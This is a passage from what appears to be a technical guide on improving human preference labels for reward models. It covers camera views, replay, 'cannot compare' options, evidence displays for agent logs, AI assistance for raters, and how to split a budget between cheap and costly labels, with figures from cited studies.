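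A team can estimate the share of wrong labels to within about 7 percentage points by checking 200 random pairs against fuller evidence. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious-looking pairs would miss the failures that look most convincing.

When a measurement and the raters disagree, the measurement can be wrong. In a robot study reported in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true total reward printed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The reward function may have left out something people care about. Showing raters the reward also makes their labels less useful as an independent check, so a team auditing its labels should hide it.

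### More cameras, replay and a way to decline

If a fact isn't visible from one camera, the most direct remedy is to add a second, synchronised camera that shows it, such as a side camera in OpenAI's grasping task. Software can also measure how much of an object each camera captures and drop views that add nothing.

The evidence for showing raters more camera views is mostly geometric. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes an interface with buttons for top, side and front views and unlimited replay, but does not test how this design affects labels. More cameras also give the rater more to watch. Showing two clips from three cameras at once takes six windows, so it may be better to play the clips one after the other, with the three views side by side.

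Letting raters choose the view makes a presentation effect harder to measure, because the view may then depend on the behaviour. For example, raters may open the side camera only when something looks wrong. A team can avoid this by showing all the cameras every time. Alternatively, it can let raters choose, record which views they open, and fix the views for a random sample of pairs.

Replay helps when a rater has looked away or missed a quick movement, and repeating a 1.5-second clip takes little time. De Heuvel's participants could not replay the paths. Control over length could also help, since a rater who cannot tell whether a robot is falling can ask for another second. The software must then pair the label with all the footage the rater watched, because pairing it with only the original clip would train the reward model to score that clip for what happened in the extra second.

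*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, in which raters could choose which clips to compare. They selected two groups of clips on a map of an agent's behaviours and said which group was better. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and the standard one for 21 minutes each to train a simulated hopping robot.

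| | Standard pairs | Groups chosen on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given | | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The new interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants also found the new interface more demanding. One judgement of two groups creates many preference labels, so a single mistake can affect all of them.

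A simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit of grouping comes from collecting more preferences. With the same number of preferences, groups selected by software led to worse policies than single pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated rater did somewhat better than single pairs (p = 0.08), but that rater used the true rewards, which no human rater would know.

Raters also need a "cannot compare" option, separate from "equal", for when the display does not show enough. Otherwise they may record a tie, which the algorithm treats as evidence that the clips have the same value. Suppose the true difference is 1, but in 40% of comparisons raters can't see what they need and record a tie. If each tie counts as half a preference for each clip, the preference rate for the better clip falls from 73.1% to 63.9%, and the fitted difference falls to 0.57. Forcing a choice can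 be worse, since raters may guess based on which clip looks better.

Survey research supports giving raters a "cannot compare" option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of responses. Yet the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* were told to avoid the "equal" answer, and de Heuvel's participants had to state a preference. No study has yet tested how a "cannot compare" option affects learned rewards.

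A team can send these pairs to a rater with a fuller view instead of discarding them, and count them by type of behaviour. If the count for one type rises during training, the policy may be shifting toward behaviour that raters cannot follow.

### Finding the evidence in a long record

Adding cameras doesn't help raters judge agents that work on computers, and reading the whole record takes too long. A display can instead show the most relevant parts and let the rater open the rest.

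In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found that people needed only 25% of the steps in 96 web-agent runs to check the answers. Their software selects the important pages and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

Fourteen people then checked eight agent answers each, half with these pages and half with ordinary source links, with the full log available in both cases. Correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with the pages and 168 with the links. Accuracy was 82% with the pages and 75% with the links, but with only 56 answers per display, the difference could easily be chance. When the agent was wrong, people still failed to give the right answer about a third of the time.

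*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain on an easier task. Eight people looked up facts in agents' records, such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced. They answered 93% of questions correctly with a display that offered several levels of detail, compared with 80% with a standard one. They also took less time, 90 seconds per question instead of 145. One participant's score of 50% with the standard display accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. The instructions also told people where to look, whereas a rater judging an agent has to work out which facts matter.

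These results fit those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose linked checklist saved time without clearly improving accuracy. Better access to the record lets raters check more work for the same money, but it does not reliably help them notice errors, particularly in parts of the record they never open.

### Splitting the work and adding AI help

Long outputs can also be split into parts that a rater checks separately. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court files against a list of legal requirements while an AI assistant cited the relevant passages. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by over 25%. The study scored unassisted reviewers on the same separate requirements, so the gain comes from help with finding evidence, not from splitting the task.

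In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested splitting as part of a much larger study. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model's answer deceptive. In one condition, an AI model divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. In another, raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Three raters voted on each question.

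| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI model was wrong, without help | Accuracy when the AI model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | | |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Candidate answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Both kinds of help left overall accuracy nearly unchanged but made people much worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. Splitting the questions into smaller ones left raters little to do. On one set of questions about culture, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting an AI answer the smaller questions, but it provides little evidence about raters who answer them all themselves.

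What the assistant shows also affects people's accuracy in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine kinds of AI help on sentences whose accuracy an AI model was unsure about. Quotations from web pages, shown with the search results, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

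Jain and colleagues also found that the benefit did not last. As the pool of raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7%. The quotations then made no significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. A team that adopts an assistant should therefore keep an unassisted group and periodically compare its accuracy with that of the assisted raters.

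*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) supports leaving out the verdict. Participants chose which law applied to illegal online content. "Evaluative" assistance usually sets out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance as with conventional explanations.

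Critiques can also help raters. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models to write comments on faults in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also invented bugs, but reviewers working with a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

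The rater may stop checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Even noticing an error may not be enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's was wrong, barely more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

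A critique should point to a place in the record that the rater can check. The rater should answer once before seeing the critique and again afterward. Keeping both answers also lets the team measure how often critiques improve or worsen labels.

### Many cheap labels or a few costly ones

Labels from full views cost more than labels from clips, so a team has to decide how many of each to buy. Suppose a clip label costs $0.10 and a full-view label costs $1. Suppose also that two behaviours are equally good, that clips make one look better by a fixed amount, and that full views are unbiased. The table shows the typical error in the fitted difference between the behaviours, combining random error with the bias.

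| Budget | Clips only, bias of 0.1 | Clips only, bias of 0.4 | Full view only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| $100 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Clips are better when the budget or the bias is small. The full view becomes better at a budget of about $22 if the bias is 0.4, and at about $360 if it is 0.1. A team therefore needs to measure the bias to choose sensibly between them.

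Training on a mixture of cheap and correct labels can work better than training on either kind alone. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about short texts, first on cheap labels written by a much smaller model and then on correct ones. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10.

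| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Cheap labels took up about half of the money at $257 and only about 4% at $1,025. Mallen and Belrose explain the middle range by diminishing returns. Cheap labels teach the model a good deal at first, but once it has learned what they contain, further money is better spent on correct labels. Choosing the examples that the partly trained model was least sure about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at the other budgets.

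Label errors caused by a display may require more of the costly labels than this table suggests. The large model's earlier training had already covered much of what the task required, which helped it overcome some of the small model's mistakes. A reward model for a robot often starts without such training. The experiments also used right-or-wrong labels instead of preferences. The view term is another way to combine the two kinds of label, with v = 1 for clips and v = 0 for the full view, as long as some behaviours of each type appear in both.

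Later research has tried to use human checks only where they are needed. Jain and colleagues accepted an AI model's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with this routing, and 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations. Shi and colleagues had less success across their eight datasets. Perfect routing between one AI model and unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Yet in 260 tests, even the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the better of the two sources.

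Routing works only if there are signs of which cheap labels are wrong. For clips, useful signs include a "cannot compare" answer, disagreement between views, and a simulator record showing that an object was out of sight. None of these signs appears when a display misleads everyone, so part of the budget for expensive labels should go to randomly chosen pairs.

### An order for a limited budget

The cheapest steps come first here, except that the check against fuller evidence comes before anything that depends on its result.

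| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. List what makes the behaviour good or bad but does not appear on screen, and add a camera, marker or log entry for it. | Geometry, and one robot task where visual markers solved the problem |
| 2. Fix one presentation for the main run, store its settings with every label, and offer replay and "cannot compare". | Reasoning, with some support from survey research |
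| 3. Check about 200 random pairs against the full record or measured results. | Experiments in which approval and correctness came apart; the sample size is arithmetic |
| 4. If the choice of view is still open, run the repeat-pair test with about 30 people. | Statistical reasoning; experiments have used repeats, but within one presentation |
| 5. For long records, link each claim to its evidence and leave out the AI's verdict. | Experiments on fact-checking, legal review and web agents |
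| 6. Divide the remaining money between clips and full views according to the bias found in step 3. | Experiments on text classification, and arithmetic for preferences |
| 7. Repeat step 3 on clips from the trained policy. | Reasoning, since training may find faults that the first sample did not contain |

A team that can run only one check should choose step 3. The repeat-pair test better isolates the effect of a camera or playback speed, but it can give a good result even when every rater makes the same mistake.
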